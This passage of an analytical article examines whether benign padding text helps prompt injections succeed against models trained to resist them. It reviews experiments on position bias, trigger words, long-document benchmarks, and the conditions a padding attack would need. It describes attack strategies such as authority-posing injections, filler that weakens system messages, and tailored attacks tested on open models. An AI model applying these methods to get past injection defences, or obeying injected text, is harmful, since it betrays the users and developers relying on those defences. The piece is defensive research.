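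The Mistral results are better evidence of position bias. The template that Li and colleagues print for Mistral puts both questions in the same block of trusted instructions, with no data field. The refusal rate for the second question still rose from 2.3% to 89.6% with SecAlign and to 62.2% with StruQ. The format was probably unfamiliar to the trained models, which are designed for prompts with a separate data field. But that should have affected the first question too, and the models still answered it nearly every time.

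The comparison with the original models is less certain because Li and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether those models received the questions in pairs or one at a time. If the questions came one at a time, some of the rise could come from asking two at once. A further test, which put five MMLU questions in each of 173 prompts, makes this unlikely to be the main cause. The original Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

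### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

For the second suspected bias, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts from NotInject, each containing three words common in attacks. They asked each model whether the prompt was an injection, and compared the results with those for about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows how often the models wrongly said yes:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words |
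|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral before training | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0% |

SecAlign had small effects on errors on prompts with attack words. It raised Llama 3's errors from 8 prompts to 18 and lowered Mistral's from 3 to none. Refusals rose by about 40 to 50% only in two separate detectors, ProtectAI's and Lakera's, and the prompts contained three trigger words. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that a single trigger word raised refusals by 40 to 50% in both trained models and separate detectors.

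Li and colleagues designed a control in which a neutral technical term of similar length replaced the trigger word. They say that the neutral terms didn't raise refusals, but they give no figures. When they removed the trigger words from the same prompts, ProtectAI's false positives fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's from 11.5% to 1.7%. Two other detectors barely changed and still flagged most of the prompts. This is good evidence that attack words raise the scores of some detectors. There is no such test for the trained models, and asking a model to classify a prompt doesn't show how it would act on it.

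The topic result is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues say that training cut Llama 3's average accuracy on the three exams from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. They attribute these drops to topics missing from the training data, but they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

They describe this as a test with one question per prompt. But every average except StruQ's 12.8% matches what their two-question prompts would give, so most of the apparent topic effect probably comes from counting the unanswered second questions again. Accuracy on the first MMLU question is more informative. It fell from 68% to 60% and 55% for Llama 3, and from about 46% to 30% and 31% for Mistral. This is a real loss of ability, but the quality of the training answers could explain it just as well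 as the choice of topics could.

### Ignoring harmless text and obeying an attack

Li and colleagues' experiments show that these models use at least one surface feature, position, but not that adding harmless text would make a model obey an injection.

A model that ignores whatever comes second in a prompt would fail Li and colleagues' test completely, but it would also resist every injection placed second, however much reassuring text an attacker adds. Such a shortcut causes missed attacks only when an attack lacks the feature the model has learned to reject, and even then the model might resist for some other reason.

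In Chen and colleagues' tests, the version that had seen planted instructions only at the end was nearly useless on AgentDojo, but it wasn't clearly easier to attack. On SEP, another injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time against both versions. The first version looked worse only on web navigation, where 6.0% of attacks partly succeeded against it, compared with 1.2% against the other version. Based on the published percentages, that is probably a difference between five cases and one.

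As with detectors, the direct test is to keep an injection fixed and change the harmless text around it.

### Harmless sentences before the instruction

Wang and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a new instruction. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising what attacks look like. They then tested it as a password checker against attacks in the user's text.

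The model improved greatly on some attacks but blocked only 33% of the attempts to take it over, up from 4%. It failed, for example, when the attacker asked for a grammar check of the phrase "Access Granted". Grammar checking resembled the tasks in its training system messages. When Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user texts in their validation examples, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task, largely regardless of whether they came from the system or the user.

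Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of takeover attempts the model blocked to 72%. Wang and colleagues then put harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" at the start of the system message, before the instruction about passwords. In one test, the model should have answered yes or no, while the user's text tried to make it begin with a different word. The model was right every time without the harmless sentences. Adding the first few lowered its accuracy to below 50%, and each further one lowered it slightly more.

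Here harmless text does make a model follow an injected instruction it had resisted. But the text was in the system message, where an outside attacker can't write, so this isn't benign-feature padding. The risk is that a developer accidentally weakens the model by adding a few lines of boilerplate.

The content of the harmless sentences didn't seem to matter much. Meaningless tokens also weakened the model, as did changing the numbers that mark each token's position, without adding any text. Harmless sentences placed after the password instruction did much less damage. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model gave special authority to whatever came closest to the beginning.

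They could reduce this effect by training on examples with filler before the main instruction, but they expected each such fix to leave other shortcuts in place. They preferred to put a large gap in the position numbers between the system and user text to make the two easier to tell apart. With the original training data, this raised resistance to system-message extraction from 33% to 62%, but resistance to takeovers only from 33% to 37%.

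### Longer documents around an injection

*LongPIBench* suggests that long documents are a serious problem for models trained to resist prompt injection, and an outside attacker can lengthen a document by adding text. At most 1% of attacks succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on three benchmarks with short texts, but 78% succeeded on *LongPIBench*'s papers, résumés, emails and code reviews.

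Length isn't the only difference between those two figures. *LongPIBench* describes the comparison as using the same attack throughout, but the 78% is exactly the average of its results for a different and stronger attack, where the injection poses as a message from someone in authority. The attacker's goals also differ. One injection claims that the conference organisers have already decided to accept a paper because of its quality, and asks for a high rating. A model could ignore the request and still give a high rating based on the claim. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to disregard instructions in its data, but not to discount false statements there.

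*LongPIBench* also reports a controlled test that varied only the amount of benign text, and adding more weakened defences. This is the closest evidence that padding can help an injection against a defended model, but it doesn't show that the model treats benign content as a sign of safety. *LongPIBench* suggests that the extra text may instead dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or change where the injection and the trusted instruction sit. Either effect could occur with text that has no benign features.

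Experiments on models without this training support the second explanation. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) used a language model to expand 694 short passages, each with a question, to about 4,000 words on the same topic, then ran the same five types of attack on the short and long versions. With no defence, length made little difference. The average success rate rose from 70.5% to 75.5% against Llama 3.1 70B and fell slightly against a Qwen model.

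Some written warnings became much weaker on longer passages. Attack success rose from 43% to 81% with a reminder before the passage not to follow instructions in it, and from 51% to 80% with a general warning about malicious content. But when Phan and colleagues repeated the user's question after the passage, attacks succeeded slightly less often on long passages than on short ones, for all three models they tested. This suggests that extra text doesn't simply dilute every defence. The repeated question may have held up because it stayed at the end, close to where the model starts its answer, however long the passage was.

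*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar effect for jailbreaks. Its researchers inserted passages from old books between a protective system message and a fixed attack. The more text they added, the less the system message helped, until the model did worse than one given the same text without the message. Book passages aren't especially typical of safe requests, so the distance between the system message and the attack is again the more likely cause.

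*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found no statistically significant link between file length and the success of attacks on GPT-5.4 across 15 files from coding projects. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often in longer files (a correlation of −0.34), but with so few files, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.2. A strong tendency for longer files to help attackers is therefore unlikely in this setting. However, the files also differed in type and purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

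None of these experiments repeats Biswas's matched-length control on a model trained to resist injection. If such a model followed injected instructions more often with an ordinary document than with neutral filler of the same length, it would be treating benign content as evidence of safety, as Cylance's network did with text from games.

### More varied training and the laboratories' tests

StruQ and SecAlign trained models on a narrow range of attack examples. About 90% of SecAlign's examples added a plain instruction to the data, and the other 10% imitated a finished answer followed by a new instruction. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that, on a wider range of tasks and injections, both methods worked less well against existing attacks than their developers had reported.

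Guo and colleagues at OpenAI have since trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts, and generated new attacks as the model learned. Its average score for following the instruction hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, some quite different from the training examples and some written by human attackers. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of other abilities. The model also reached the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injections against agents.

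These results make it less likely that the model learned only one narrow pattern, because a crude rule about position or wording should fail on some of the 16 tests. The model could still have learned shortcuts that work on all of them. The injection test was also static, meaning its attacks didn't change in response to the model, and Guo and colleagues didn't report how harmless text around a fixed attack affected the result.

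Another approach removes suspicious wording from the training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training on pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions, with a short program computing the answer to each. Both instructions ask for ordinary operations on text, so a model can't easily use their wording to decide which one to ignore. It has to use something else, ideally where each instruction came from.

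Recent commercial models still follow some injections in long documents. *LongPIBench* reports that its authority-posing attack succeeded 61% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, compared with 8% when there was no attack. But the test put the whole document in the user's message, where a model trained on the instruction hierarchy is expected to follow instructions that don't conflict with the system message. The result should concern developers who paste documents into user messages, but it isn't a fair measure of how GPT-5.6 treats text returned by its tools.

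Tests on agents use more realistic sources of injected text. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 real sequences of agent actions from coding and personal-assistant tasks. It chose places where an outsider could plausibly insert text of any length, and had an attack model called Shade write an injection for each. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attack's assigned objective. Shade had trained against Claude models, so a low success rate on another company's model might be partly because Shade's attacks didn't transfer.

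Those places could hold text of any length, so Shade could surround its injections with harmless text. A success rate from such a test includes the effect of any padding the attacker tried, which makes it more useful for judging a product's overall risk than a rate from a test with short fixed attacks. Anthropic's 8.0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser is the same kind of measurement. Neither test was designed to show which attacks succeeded because of the text around them.

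Injections tailored to a defence usually succeed more often than fixed ones. For example, Phan and colleagues' filter let through 0.4% of fixed attacks on long passages but 23% of tailored ones.

### What padding would need against a trained model

The first condition for a padding attack is that benign features lower a harm score. A language model trained to resist prompt injection has no separate harm score, so the nearest equivalent is the probability that it follows the injected instruction. Added text can raise that probability in some defended systems, but in the experiments so far, distance or position is a more likely cause than the benign content itself.

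The second condition, adding text without harming the payload, is easy to meet with malware. But a language model reads the payload and the padding together, so extra text could make it less likely to act on the injection. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't much of an obstacle, since attacks on undefended models succeeded about as often in 4,000 words as in a short passage.

Finding out which text helps an injection succeed is harder than it was with spam filters or Cylance's engine. An attacker sees only whether the model acted on the injection, and the same injection can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An attacker would need about 550 attempts with each of two injections to tell an 8% success rate from a 4% one, at the usual statistical standards. A spam filter with fixed weights gives the same verdict every time, so one test message shows whether a version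 passes. Attackers can still experiment without using the victim's system, because anyone can download an open model such as Meta-SecAlign, and many commercial models are available to anyone with an account.

The last condition is that no other check stops the attack. An injection is useful to an attacker only if the model takes an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, which developers can limit. Chen and colleagues recommend combining trained resistance with detectors and restrictions on what an agent may do. A rule requiring the user's approval before an agent emails unknown addresses doesn't depend on the text the model reads, so adding harmless text to a document can't weaken it.
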